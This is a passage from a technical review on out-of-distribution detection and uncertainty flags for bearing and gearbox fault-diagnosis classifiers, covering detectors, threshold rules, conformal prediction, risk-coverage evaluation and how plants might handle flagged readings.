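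A nearest-neighbour detector scores a reading by its distance to nearby training readings, without assuming anything about the shape of the clusters. The user chooses the number of neighbours. *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) used 50 or 200, depending on the image dataset. With bearing data, the 50 nearest neighbours may all come from one recording, and the score then mostly measures similarity to one bearing on one day.

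Vaerenberg and colleagues tested two other detectors on the features of a network that graded gear pitting. A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around the training features, with a setting, here 1%, for the share of training readings that may fall outside. The local outlier factor compares how crowded the space around a reading is with the space around its neighbours. If a reading is 2 units from its neighbours and they are typically 0.5 units from theirs, its factor is roughly 4. Unlike a single distance limit, this allows for clusters of different tightness. The researchers used 100 neighbours and again treated 1% of the training data as anomalous.

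These detectors cannot recover information the network has discarded. If the network gives a pitted ball the same features as an outer-race fault, every score computed from those features will indicate that the reading is familiar.

### Reconstruction error

The detectors so far work with a trained fault classifier. A plant without any fault recordings can train an autoencoder on healthy data instead. This network compresses a window or spectrum into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the original from them. For an input $x$ with $n$ values and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$, the score is the mean squared error:

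$$s(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(x_j - \hat{x}_j)^2$$

A network trained only on healthy vibration should reconstruct anything else poorly. A high score therefore means that the reading is unlike the healthy recordings. The cause could be a fault, a new speed or a loose sensor, and the score alone doesn't show which.

A low score is not fully reliable either. Bouman and Heskes (2025) proved in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* that simple autoencoders can perfectly rebuild some inputs that are arbitrarily far from the training data. Suppose the healthy readings are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), where each number is the height of a vibration peak. The autoencoder needs to store only the average of the two heights. It rebuilds (1, 3) as (2, 2), an error of 1 in each peak, so the detector flags that reading. But it rebuilds (30, 30) exactly, so the detector misses it even though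 both peaks are ten times as high as the highest healthy peak.

Bouman and Heskes observed similar failures in more complex networks, including a tendency to accurately reconstruct points between two groups of normal data. If a plant records healthy vibration at two speeds, an abnormal reading between the two groups might therefore get a low anomaly score. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) still describes the basic assumption that anomalies reconstruct badly as not generally reliable.

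### Setting the threshold

Every score needs a threshold, and the choice of threshold affects how many readings the detector flags. Three rules for choosing it use only familiar data.

The interquartile rule starts with the scores of held-out familiar readings. With $Q_1$ the value below which a quarter of the scores lie, and $Q_3$ the value below which three quarters lie, the threshold is

$$\tau = Q_3 + 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1)$$

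If $Q_1$ is 0.01 and $Q_3$ is 0.05, the threshold is 0.05 + 1.5 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 0.11. The rule would flag about 0.35% of familiar readings if their scores followed a bell curve. Entropies do not follow a bell curve, since most lie close to 0 and a few are much larger. In Jalayer and colleagues' tests, the rule flagged 9% to 15% of familiar readings on average, depending on the type of network.

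Setting the threshold at a percentile of the held-out scores determines the share of familiar readings that exceed it. At the 95th percentile, that share is 5%.

To set the threshold, Zhou and colleagues sort held-out readings from most to least certain and accept as many as they can while keeping the share of wrong diagnoses among them below a target. Their entropy threshold was 1.005 for a target of 3% and 0.325 for a target of 0.5%. These entropies must use base-2 logarithms, because one reported value is 1.814 and natural logarithms allow at most 1.39 for four classes. In base 2, an even split between two faults has an entropy of 1, so the 3% threshold would accept the reading on which two networks were certain of one fault and two of another, while the 0.5% threshold would flag it.

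With examples of unfamiliar data, a researcher can instead pick the threshold that best separates them from familiar data. Jalayer and colleagues did this by maximising the F1 score of the flags. In one test, the threshold for the four identical networks was 0.0006 under the interquartile rule and 0.0901 after tuning, 150 times as high. But the tuning used examples of the same held-out fault that the detector later had to find, and a plant has no recordings of a fault it has never seen. Tuning on a different fault may not help much because, as *Are Ensemble Classifiers Powerful Enough for the Detection and Diagnosis* (2020) points out, the range of possible unfamiliar data is far larger than that of familiar data.

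Data leakage affects thresholds as well as accuracy. Jalayer and colleagues started a new 512-sample window every 200 samples and divided the windows at random, so many held-out windows shared most of their samples with a training window. The networks assigned almost all the probability to one class for these windows. The lowest interquartile threshold was about 0.0001, which a reading exceeds unless its top probability is around 99.999%. Readings from a healthy bearing that was not in the training data would probably exceed this threshold most of the time. Held-out readings from other bearings would give a more realistic threshold.

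### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single diagnosis with a set of possible diagnoses and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. It works with any classifier, but needs labelled calibration readings that played no part in training. Mei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Prediction Set in Fault Detection with Risk Guarantees via Significance Tests*, applied it to bearings as follows:

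1. For each calibration reading, compute the strangeness of its true label, $s = 1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the classifier gave that label.
2. For a new reading, compute the strangeness of every possible label in the same way.
3. For each label, count the calibration readings with a higher strangeness, add 1, and divide by the number of calibration readings plus 1. The result is the label's p-value.
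4. Keep every label whose p-value is above the accepted risk $\alpha$.

Suppose nine calibration readings have strangeness 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.70, and the accepted risk is 10%. A new reading gets probabilities of 0.10 for healthy, 0.75 for inner race and 0.15 for outer race. The inner-race label has a strangeness of 0.25, one minus its probability. Three calibration readings exceed that, so its p-value is 4/10. None exceeds the strangeness of the other two labels, so their p-values are 1/10, which is not above the 10% risk, and the set contains only "inner race". If the probabilities had been 0.05, 0.50 and 0.45, both faults would have had a p-value of 2/10 and stayed in the set.

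If the new reading comes from the same source as the nine calibration readings, its true label is equally likely to hold any of the ten ranks from least to most strange. The method drops the true label only if it ranks as the strangest, which happens one time in ten. The resulting sets therefore contain the right diagnosis at least 90% of the time, averaged over all readings.

Under distribution shift, the new reading no longer comes from the same source as the calibration readings, so the argument fails. Suppose the calibration readings come from 1,500 rpm, and the classifier gives a reading of an inner-race fault at 900 rpm a 0.99 probability of being healthy. The true label, "inner-race fault", then has a strangeness of at least 0.99, higher than any in the calibration data. The method drops that label and leaves only "healthy" in the set, which looks like a confident answer.

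Prediction sets can become much less reliable on new data. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), a study of kidney disease, sets designed to contain the right answer 90% of the time did so only 22% to 25% of the time on a new group of patients. Some of the models nearly always gave a single answer.

It is also hard to predict how much coverage, the share of prediction sets that contain the right answer, will be lost. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) followed eight supply-chain prediction tasks through the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage fell by less than 1% on some tasks and by more than 70% on others. Standard measures of shift, including the maximum mean discrepancy, detected a shift in all eight tasks but hardly predicted how much coverage each would lose.

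One fix is to give more weight to calibration readings that resemble the new data. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that this restores the guarantee under covariate shift, where the inputs change but the right answer for a given input stays the same. A change of speed can break that condition, as the Paderborn peaks near 75 Hz show.

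Mei and colleagues avoided the problem by taking labelled calibration readings from the target dataset. They trained five networks on CWRU and tested them on bearing data from Southeast University in China, and then did the reverse. Accuracy was only 24% to 36% with four classes, but the prediction sets still contained the right label as often as guaranteed, because they included most of the labels. At a risk level of 10%, the average set had 3.0 to 3.8 of the four labels.

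Mei and colleagues also state that their method limits false alarms to the chosen risk, but their guarantee does not imply this. Their rule reports a fault whenever the set contains a fault label, even if the set also contains "healthy". Only one of the four labels is healthy, so any set with two or more labels triggers an alarm. With sets as large as theirs, the rule would report a fault for most healthy bearings.

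## How well the detectors flag wrong diagnoses

A common way to test an OOD detector is to leave one type of fault out of the classifier's training data and then count how often the detector flags it. Han and Li (2022) applied deep ensembles to such unseen faults in *Out-of-distribution detection-assisted trustworthy machinery fault diagnosis*. Their system warned the user when the ensemble's uncertainty passed a threshold, and they reported significant advantages in two case studies. Later, more detailed studies show that a detector can be good at noticing unfamiliar readings but not much help at finding wrong diagnoses.

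### Hiding a fault type from the classifier

Jalayer and colleagues sorted CWRU recordings into six classes: healthy, inner race, ball, and outer race with the defect at three different positions around the ring. They held out one class at a time, trained on the others, and used entropy to flag readings. Of the four models they compared, the mixed ensemble of two network designs gave these results:

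| Threshold | Readings of the hidden class flagged | Readings of known classes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Interquartile rule | 97.5% | 10.3% |
| Tuned with examples of the hidden class | 89.1% | 1.8% |

The interquartile row is closer to what a plant could achieve, because the tuned threshold was set using the class that was supposed to be unknown. The tuned threshold seems to make the better trade-off, since it misses 8 more hidden-class readings in a hundred but wrongly flags 8 fewer known ones.

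Even that row probably understates how often the ensemble would flag readings of a known fault on a new bearing. Jalayer and colleagues split overlapping windows at random, so the known test readings were near-copies of training readings, and the ensemble still flagged one in ten of them.

The hidden faults may also have been too easy to detect. When the hidden class is the inner-race or ball fault, the training data also lacks the bearings that carry that damage, so the ensemble could flag a reading because the bearing is new, regardless of its fault. The tests lacked a control with a known fault on an unseen bearing. If the classifier diagnoses that reading correctly, a good detector should not flag it.

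When the hidden class is one of the three outer-race positions, the classifier has still been trained on the other two. If it labels a defect at the side of the load zone as one opposite the load zone, that counts as an error on an unknown class, but the maintenance team would replace the same bearing either way.

Jalayer and colleagues also added noise to the readings. Even the mixed ensemble did not flag about half of the readings with slight noise. This is a failure only if the noise also made the diagnoses wrong, which the share of flagged readings does not show. The study did not test new loads, speeds or fault sizes, although new speeds and fault sizes were among the changes that hurt classifiers most in the benchmarks described earlier.

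### The 2023 gearbox challenge

A 2023 data challenge run by the Prognostics and Health Management Society included new speeds and new damage levels. It concerned gears, so the numbers don't carry over to bearings, but it is useful because its scoring rule specified how much flagging a prediction changed the score.

The organisers drilled progressively worse pits into the gear teeth of one test gearbox without taking it apart between tests. Severity ran from 0 (healthy) to 10, and the training data covered seven of these eleven levels. For each recording, a team had to predict the severity and could mark its prediction as unreliable. The network of Vaerenberg and colleagues put all its probability on one level, so a prediction $d$ levels away from the truth scored

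$$s = c\left(1 - \frac{d}{2}\right)$$

where $c$ is 0.2 for a flagged prediction and 1 otherwise. A flag therefore removes 80% of the points, whether they are gains or losses.

| Levels off | Score without a flag | Score with a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| 4 | −1.0 | −0.2 |

Flagging a prediction helps only if the prediction's expected score is negative, which means an expected error of more than two levels. Flagging a prediction that is wrong by one level loses 0.4 points.

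Vaerenberg and colleagues set aside parts of the training data to imitate the final test. One part was a random fifth of the recordings, another was all recordings at 900 and 1,200 rpm, and a third was all recordings at severities 2 and 8. They tried two detectors on the network's internal features, a one-class SVM and the local outlier factor. The last row of the table is derived from the rule and gives the score for flagging every prediction.

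| | Known speeds and severities | Unseen speeds | Unseen severities |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0.968 | 0.293 | 0.030 |
| One-class SVM | 0.952 | 0.099 | 0.050 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.945 | 0.164 | 0.007 |
| Every prediction flagged | 0.194 | 0.059 | 0.006 |

The average score of 0.293 at unseen speeds means that predictions were about 1.4 levels off, and the 0.030 at unseen severities means they were about 1.9 levels off. The network could not have done very well on the unseen severities. With levels 2 and 8 removed from the training data, the nearest remaining level is one step from level 2 and two steps from level 8. A network that can only predict levels it has trained on would therefore score at most 0.5 on level 2 and 0 on level 8, or 0.25 overall if the two were equally common.

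At unseen speeds, the one-class SVM lowered the average score by 0.194. A flag removes 80% of a prediction's points, so the flagged predictions must have contributed most of the original score (0.194 / 0.8, or 0.24, of 0.293). The flagged readings may well have been unlike the training data, but the predictions were still good enough to be worth keeping.

By the same calculation, the flagged predictions at unseen severities had been worsening the score by 0.025, so flagging them helped a little. The improvement of 0.02 could be chance, because it is smaller than the standard deviation across five training runs without the detector (0.049). The local outlier factor made the score slightly worse.

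How useful these flags appear depends on the scoring rule. If a prediction had earned 1 point for the exact severity and lost 1 for anything else, a network that could output only known severity levels would have been wrong on every unseen severity, and every flag on those cases would have improved the score.

For the final submission, Vaerenberg and colleagues switched the detector off whenever the training data didn't include that combination of speed and load. They knew the speed and load of each recording, so they didn't have to infer a change of condition from the vibration. The submission, an ensemble of five networks, scored 282.2 out of a possible 800, or 0.35 per recording.

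Changing the network's inputs improved results at unseen speeds more than either detector did. A network given vibration signals averaged over many turns of the gear, after a step that evens out the spectrum, scored 0.65 at those speeds. The same network design scored 0.28 with ordinary spectra. But the network with averaged inputs scored −0.14 on unseen severities, so Vaerenberg and colleagues kept the ordinary spectra.

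### An unfamiliar reading can have a correct diagnosis

A detector scores how much a reading differs from the training data, but a maintenance team wants to know whether the diagnosis is wrong. Both the gearbox scores and the slight-noise results reflect this difference. The bearing data include correct and wrong diagnoses both for readings that resemble the training data and for readings that don't.

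| | Correct diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Reading resembles the training data | Known fault, known condition | Inner-race fault at 900 rpm with its peak near 75 Hz, where outer-race faults peak at 1,500 rpm |
| Reading is unlike the training data | Known fault at a lower torque, if the classifier copes with the change | Pitted ball, when the classifier has no class for ball faults |

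Suppose a classifier diagnoses 50 readings at its training speed and 50 at a new speed, and gets 45 right in each group. A detector that flags all the new-speed readings and no others identifies the shift perfectly. But 45 of its 50 flags are on correct diagnoses, and the error rate among the unflagged readings is 10%, the same as without the detector.

*TrustLoRA* (2025), a paper on machine learning in general, uses separate names for the two tasks. OOD detection in the narrow sense rejects readings from classes the classifier doesn't know and accepts readings from known classes, even if their diagnoses are wrong. Failure detection rejects wrong diagnoses whatever the cause. Failure detection is harder when conditions change, because known classes under a new condition are hard to tell from new classes. A test like Jalayer and colleagues', which hides a fault type but keeps the conditions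 the same, avoids that difficulty.

Researchers also disagree about whether a change of condition should trigger a flag. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) reports that some want classifiers to cope with every such change and would flag only new classes. Others also flag changes of condition, which the paper supports because some of these changes take a classifier outside the range in which it is reliable. The paper notes that changes range from harmless ones to ones that make the task impossible, with no agreed boundary between them.

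The Paderborn results suggest that neither policy works under all operating conditions. Nagaswetha and Pathak's neural operator scored 0.95 after a cut in torque, so flagging every low-torque reading would mostly have discarded correct diagnoses. It scored 0.36 after the speed dropped to 900 rpm, where almost any flag on a faulty bearing would have been justified.

The right response to a flag also depends on its cause. An unknown fault calls for an inspection, whereas a new speed may only call for more recordings of a healthy machine. *An uncertainty decomposition-based automated out-of-distribution detection framework* (2025) counts both unknown faults and abnormal operating conditions as out of distribution, and criticises existing Bayesian methods because they cannot tell such anomalies apart.

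### Error rate against the share of readings accepted

The more useful test for a plant is to accept diagnoses in order from most to least certain and track the error rate among those accepted. Plotting that error rate against coverage, the share of readings accepted, gives a risk-coverage curve.

Ten diagnoses, ranked from most to least certain, might turn out R R R W R R W W R W, where R is right and W is wrong. Accepting the first three gives an error rate of zero, accepting the first five gives 20%, and accepting all ten gives 40%. The average error rate over all ten cut-offs, 0.20, is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), and lower is better. Ranking the diagnoses at random would give 0.40 on average, the overall error rate. A perfect ranking, with the four wrong diagnoses last, would give 0.11.

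The AURC depends on the classifier as well as the detector, because a classifier that makes fewer mistakes starts from a lower error rate. Comparing the AURC with the overall error rate helps show what the detector contributes. Error rates also count missed faults and false alarms equally, so two detectors with the same risk-coverage curve may differ greatly in their value to a plant.

### Flags under familiar conditions

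Even simple scores find wrong diagnoses well when the test conditions match the training conditions. *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* measured this for a network that predicts a fault frequency along with its diagnosis. The study compares that prediction with the frequency calculated for the diagnosed fault from bearing geometry and shaft speed. If the network reports an outer-race fault but predicts 120 Hz when the calculated frequency is 76 Hz, something is wrong. The table shows the error rate of fault diagnoses on Paderborn data, grouped by the size of the gap between the two frequencies.

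| Gap between predicted and calculated frequency | Diagnoses | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 Hz | 14,315 | 5 | 0.03% |
| 5–10 Hz | 1,720 | 9 | 0.52% |
| 10–20 Hz | 658 | 11 | 1.67% |
| Over 20 Hz | 1,339 | 205 | 15.31% |

Flagging every diagnosis with a gap over 20 Hz would reject 7% of them and catch 205 of the 230 errors, cutting the error rate among accepted diagnoses from 1.28% to 0.15%. About 85% of the flagged diagnoses would still be correct, because when errors are rare, even a detector that ranks diagnoses well mostly flags correct ones.

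The frequency gap separated wrong from right diagnoses less well than ordinary softmax confidence. On Paderborn, confidence had an AUROC of 0.983 and the gap had 0.970. The energy score, which treats a reading as doubtful when all its raw class scores are low, had 0.971. On the Jiangnan data, which mix three shaft speeds, confidence had 0.969 and the gap had 0.871.

The gap is more useful as a second check alongside the classifier's confidence. Among Paderborn diagnoses with a confidence above 0.99, 14 were wrong, and the gap exceeded 10 Hz for seven of them. Flagging gaps above 10 Hz caught those seven but also flagged 898 correct diagnoses.

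These results come from an easy setting. The Paderborn recordings were all made at the same speed, torque and radial force, the faults were all machined, and the researchers split half-overlapping windows at random into training and test sets. The Jiangnan test readings came from the same speeds as the training readings. The classifier was about 99% accurate on both datasets, so the detectors had only rare borderline cases to find.

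The check also covers only fault diagnoses, because a healthy bearing has no fault frequency to compare. In the Paderborn test, the network labelled 182 faulty windows as healthy. These made up 44% of its errors and are the kind that cost a plant most. For these windows, the predicted frequency usually matched the wrong label, so both outputs were wrong.

That gap in coverage would matter most after a change of speed. At 900 rpm, Nagaswetha and Pathak's operator labelled nearly every faulty window healthy, and the frequency check isn't applied to windows with that label. In principle, the check could still catch a network that had memorised 76 Hz for outer-race faults, because the calculated frequency changes with shaft speed and would differ by 30 Hz at 900 rpm.

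### Flags at a speed absent from training

Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues came closest to testing flags on an unseen speed, using the Jiangnan data. They analysed the flags only for the test at 1,000 rpm, after training at 600 and 800 rpm. Their combined algorithms did best at this speed out of the three held-out speeds, but were still wrong 59.4% of the time. The researchers ranked the diagnoses by several uncertainty scores.

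| Score used to rank the diagnoses | Error rate, all accepted | Error rate, most certain half accepted | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the averaged probabilities | 59.4% | 44.2% | 0.392 |
| Highest averaged probability | 59.4% | 46.6% | 0.405 |
| Gap between the two highest probabilities | 59.4% | 49.7% | 0.422 |
| Number of algorithms that disagree | 59.4% | 47.9% | 0.445 |
| Logistic regression alone, own confidence | 42.1% | 42.5% | 0.377 |

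The half of the diagnoses with the lowest entropy has a clearly lower error rate than the rest, but 44% of that half are still wrong, which is too many for any plant to act on. Even after rejecting half the readings, the combined algorithms have a higher error rate than logistic regression has on all of them.

Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues single out logistic regression's confidence as the best score because it has the lowest AURC, but most of that advantage comes from the classifier. Logistic regression has an overall error rate of 42.1%, so a random ranking would give an AURC of about 0.42, and ranking by confidence lowers this only to 0.377. Accepting only the most confident half of its predictions doesn't reduce the error rate at all. Entropy lowers the AURC of the combined algorithms much more, from 0.594 to 0.392, but they start much higher. In this test, the choice of classifier mattered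 more than the choice of detector.

The error rate does not rise steadily with entropy either. Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues divided the diagnoses into tenths by entropy. The most certain tenth was wrong 15.5% of the time and the fifth tenth 84.5%, while the five tenths with higher entropy were wrong 71% to 78% of the time. Accepting the most certain 40% of diagnoses instead of the most certain 50% would lower the error rate among accepted diagnoses from 44% to about 34%, so a small change in the threshold can have a large effect.

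Among the half of the diagnoses with the lowest entropy, the error rate was 28% where all three algorithms agreed and 64% where at least one differed. Combining disagreement with entropy still added almost nothing to entropy alone. Even the best possible combination, with thresholds picked in hindsight from the errors themselves, lowered the AURC by less than 0.0001. The entropy of the averaged probabilities already reflects disagreement, so a stricter entropy threshold does nearly the same job.

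Wrong diagnoses seem harder to flag at an unfamiliar speed than at familiar ones, though the comparison is rough. At 1,000 rpm, the average entropy of the wrong diagnoses was about one standard deviation above that of the right ones. If both groups followed bell curves, that would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.76. Softmax confidence reached 0.97 in the study that had all three Jiangnan speeds in its training data, but the two studies used different classifiers, so not all of the difference is due to speed.

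The 1,000 rpm readings come from only four recordings, one per class, and neighbouring windows overlap by half, so the peak in the fifth tenth could reflect one unusual recording. The coverage figures also come from ranking the new-speed readings against one another. A plant would have to set its threshold beforehand from familiar readings, and might then accept far more or far fewer than half of the new-speed readings.

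In a newer part of the study, Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues got a better ranking of diagnoses by comparing two logistic regressions that use different descriptions of the same window. One received the twelve statistics of strength and shape, and the other received eleven features of the spectrum. The more their class probabilities differed, the less the researchers trusted the first model's diagnosis. This gave an AURC of 0.287, compared with 0.365 for that model's own entropy. When they trained at 600 rpm only and tested at 1,000 rpm, the AURCs were 0.542 and 0.734.

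The Jiangnan models were also tested on CWRU recordings, which any detector should flag because they come from a different machine. The entropy of the combined algorithms fell, meaning that their predictions became more confident on a machine absent from the training data. Agreement between the two models with different inputs, however, dropped from 53% of diagnoses to 3%. Algorithms that share the same twelve inputs can make the same errors, and adding a model that uses a second description of the signal makes this less likely. The evidence so far comes from one pair of datasets, and the CWRU windows are four times as long as the Jiangnan ones, which may have made the two datasets easy to tell apart.

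A plant may meet an unknown fault and a new condition together. *Physics-Informed Graph Learning with Uncertainty Awareness for Open-Set Domain Generalization* (2026) sets up that test. The training data contain only known faults, and the target data come from a changed domain and contain both known and unknown ones. The method compares each reading's distances to the known classes and rejects it under either of two rules:

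- The nearest class is more than 0.3 times as far away as the second nearest, so the reading does not clearly belong to one class.
- The nearest class is more than three standard deviations away, so the reading belongs to none of them.

The study reports reliable rejection of unknown faults. Judging the method by the standard above also requires the error rate among the readings it accepts, because a change of condition can push a known fault over either limit. The study's CWRU classes combine fault location and size, so a fault that counts as unknown may be a new size of a known one. The researchers chose the value 0.3 from a sensitivity analysis, and a plant with a new machine would have no target results to repeat that analysis with.

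### Detectors trained only on healthy bearings

A high score from a detector trained only on healthy recordings is itself an alarm, because there is no earlier diagnosis to flag. Such a detector's typical mistake is a false alarm caused by a change in a healthy machine. *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction* (2026) explains that these methods assume the training data represent the healthy readings seen in use, and that changing loads and surroundings break this assumption without any fault.

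*Machine Learning and Deep Learning Approaches for Anomaly Detection and Fault Diagnostics*, Najah's 2026 master's thesis at the Polytechnic University of Turin, measures how much an autoencoder's fault detection changes when the healthy test data come from a new bearing. Najah cut the Paderborn recordings into half-second windows, computed 178 features from the vibration and motor current, and trained the autoencoder to reconstruct the features of healthy windows. The table gives its AUROC for telling faulty windows from healthy ones, first with healthy test windows from bearings it had trained on, then with each healthy bearing held out in turn.

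| Features | Healthy test bearings seen in training | Healthy test bearing unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration | 0.945 | 0.835 |
| Motor current | 0.917 | 0.461 |
| Both | 0.989 | 0.862 |

With motor current alone, the detector's performance fell from very good to no better than guessing. The vibration detector's performance fell less, but still a lot for a change that involves no new speed, load or fault. One healthy bearing was the worst outlier, and a supervised classifier in the same thesis also failed to recognise it as healthy when it was left out of training. Najah concludes that a plant should collect healthy recordings on the machine it wants to monitor, which is usually easy.

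Najah's detectors also depended on knowing the operating condition. He scaled each feature using healthy recordings from the same speed, torque and radial force, which removes most of the change between conditions. This scaling would not be possible at a speed with no healthy recordings. An earlier attempt on raw 32-millisecond windows gave AUROCs barely above 0.5, because the reconstruction error mostly tracked signal strength, which changes with the operating condition.

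The score tended to rise with the extent of the damage, but the rank correlation was moderate (0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement). Najah used some labelled fault recordings to choose a detection threshold. At that threshold, the autoencoder using both signals detected 86% of windows at the lowest damage level, 94% at the middle level and all of them at the highest, though only two bearings have damage at the highest level.

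He then put the detector in front of a small classifier trained on twelve labelled recordings per fault class. The system marked a window as healthy if the detector's score was below a threshold, and otherwise sent it to the classifier. With the common threshold at the 99th percentile of healthy scores, the macro-F1 was 0.59, compared with 0.75 for the classifier on its own. The detector had marked about a fifth of the faulty windows as healthy, so they never reached the classifier. Lowering the threshold to the 97th percentile raised the macro-F1 to 0.68, still below the classifier alone.

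Najah's other experiments suggest that a detector of this kind is better suited to finding damage than to checking its location. When he trained a standard classifier on machined damage and tested it on damage from the life tests, it separated healthy from faulty recordings with 96% accuracy. The healthy recordings in training and test probably came from the same six bearings, which would inflate that figure. When the task included naming the location, the best macro-F1 was 0.63. The classifier is therefore often right that a bearing is damaged but wrong about where, so a flag that cancels the whole diagnosis would also cancel a correct alarm.

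## Using flags in a plant

A plant needs a rule for handling flagged readings, because cancelling the diagnosis can discard a correct alarm. The rule also has to fit into existing systems, which already produce too many alarms. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Löwenmark, Strömbergsson and colleagues, 2025) describes monitoring in the process industry, drawing on interviews in northern Sweden. Sensors send recordings to a database on a schedule or when something looks unusual. Software compares features of each recording with thresholds that analysts set for each machine part. When a feature crosses its threshold, an analyst looks at the recording and writes a maintenance order if the damage is significant.

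These systems find most faults, but fewer than 20% of their alarms are informative. The analysts wanted fewer false alarms, particularly those caused by faulty cables and sensors.

### From a reading to a decision

A sensible order is to start with the cheapest checks:

1. Check the sensor. Many accelerometers put out a steady bias voltage, which drops to near zero if the cable short-circuits and rises to the supply voltage if it breaks. A flat signal, or one cut off at the sensor's limits, also suggests a measurement fault. The software should confirm the sampling rate too, because a wrong rate can ruin a classifier's accuracy on a familiar machine.
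2. Compare the recorded speed and load with the training data. A speed between the lowest and highest training speeds is not necessarily safe, as the Jiangnan tests showed. The reading should be close to a combination of speed and load that the training data contain.
3. Score the vibration with the OOD detector, using a threshold based on familiar readings at a similar speed and load.
4. Accept the diagnosis, fall back on envelope analysis, or send the reading to an analyst.

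The second and third steps can combine in four ways:

| Speed and load | Vibration score | Likely explanation | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the training data | Low | Familiar reading | Accept the diagnosis |
| In the training data | High | New type of fault, new bearing, repair or moved sensor | Send to an analyst |
| Not in the training data | Low | The detector may have missed the change | Use envelope analysis |
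| Not in the training data | High | New speed or load, perhaps with a fault as well | Use envelope analysis, and have an analyst check the machine once at that setting |

A system that used only the vibration score would accept the diagnosis in the third case. That could be a costly mistake if the classifier misses most faults at the new speed, as Nagaswetha and Pathak's neural operator did.

Envelope analysis needs no training data from the new speed, because the shaft speed and the bearing's geometry determine the fault frequencies. Someone still has to decide how far a peak must stand out from the background to count as a sign of a fault. Some faults also leave no clear peak, so the absence of one is only weak evidence that the bearing is healthy.

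An analyst can also ask the operators to run the machine under different conditions. ISO 13373-2 (International Organization for Standardization, 2016) covers this way of refining a diagnosis. If a 76 Hz peak on the Paderborn bearing moves to 61 Hz when the shaft slows from 1,500 to 1,200 rpm, it follows the outer-race frequency. A structural resonance would stay at 76 Hz.

When only the location or severity of the damage is uncertain, the system can keep the alarm and withhold those details until someone has checked them.

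### Why recorded speed helps

A vibration score measures how unusual a signal is, but a new speed and a new fault can both make it unusual. Recording the speed helps to tell them apart because the operators or the motor's controller set the speed, and a bearing fault hardly changes it. If the vibration changes when the speed does, the new speed is the likely cause, but if the speed stays the same, the cause must be something else.

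Sun and Fink (2025), in *Continuous Test-time Domain Adaptation for Efficient Fault Detection under Evolving Operating Conditions*, describe a fault detector that separates control variables from sensor measurements, which lets it adapt to new conditions with fewer false alarms. It needs a few readings from the new system but no labelled faults. In two case studies on industrial flow facilities, it did better than existing adaptation methods.

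*Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction* also treats the operating condition as known. It assumes that a machine healthy just before a change of condition is still healthy just after. This assumption is reasonable for the first hourly reading after a speed change, but less so as time passes. The assumption also fails if the machine already had a fault too weak to detect at the old speed.

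The approach works only if the plant records every operating condition that affects the recordings. The Swedish system stores shaft speed with each recording, but plants seldom measure the radial force on a bearing, and an unrecorded change in force can look like a new fault. Even known conditions are hard to correct for completely. *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026) used regression to remove the effects of operating conditions from simulated engine data, but the remaining effects were the main source of error in the datasets with several conditions.

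### False flags at new speeds

Medapati's master's thesis at the University of Vaasa, *Experimental Analysis of Multi-Sensor Data for Motor Condition Monitoring* (2026), shows how strongly false flags can depend on speed. The data come from three motors on a test bench at the manufacturer ABB. One has a healthy bearing, and the other two have bearings contaminated with 0.2 g and 1 g of metal dust. The recordings date from 2022 to 2025 and cover 57 speeds up to 1,500 rpm. Medapati held out one speed at a time and trained on the other 56.

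Three detectors were trained only on healthy windows. One is an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and scores a window as unusual if a few splits separate it from the rest. The other two are autoencoders, one for spectra and one for raw signals. Medapati set each threshold so that the detector would flag about 5% of its training windows. The table gives the share of healthy windows that each detector flagged at some of the held-out speeds.

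| Held-out speed | Isolation forest | Spectrum autoencoder | Raw-signal autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 rpm | 45.9% | 15.1% | 52.5% |
| 500 rpm | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 535 rpm | 0% | 98.9% | 0% |
| 800 rpm | 76.8% | 52.7% | 0% |
| 1,200 rpm | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 1,500 rpm | 78.9% | 94.6% | 0% |
| Average of the ten speeds reported | 21.0% | 27.5% | 5.3% |

Averages don't show how much the results change with speed. The spectrum autoencoder would raise no false flags on a motor running at 600 rpm, but if the motor slowed to 535 rpm, it would falsely flag almost every healthy window. The raw-signal autoencoder did much better, but it missed more than half of the faulty windows at 50 rpm, where a 0.18-second window covers only about a seventh of a turn.

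The same three motors appear in training and testing, so this is a condition-wise split. Each motor also has a different level of damage, so Medapati's best classifier could have reached its average accuracy of 98.5% on the three levels by recognising the motors. The false flags would probably be more frequent on a healthy motor that was not in the training data.

The thesis also tests a rule that makes the classifiers return "inspect" when the highest class probability is 0.80 or lower. Medapati reports that the rule withheld ambiguous severity diagnoses at 535 and 1,500 rpm but gives no error rate for the diagnoses it accepted. Severity was harder to diagnose than the presence of damage. At 535 rpm, a network using spectra told healthy from damaged bearings with 92% accuracy but identified the correct level of damage only 45% of the time.

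### The load on staff

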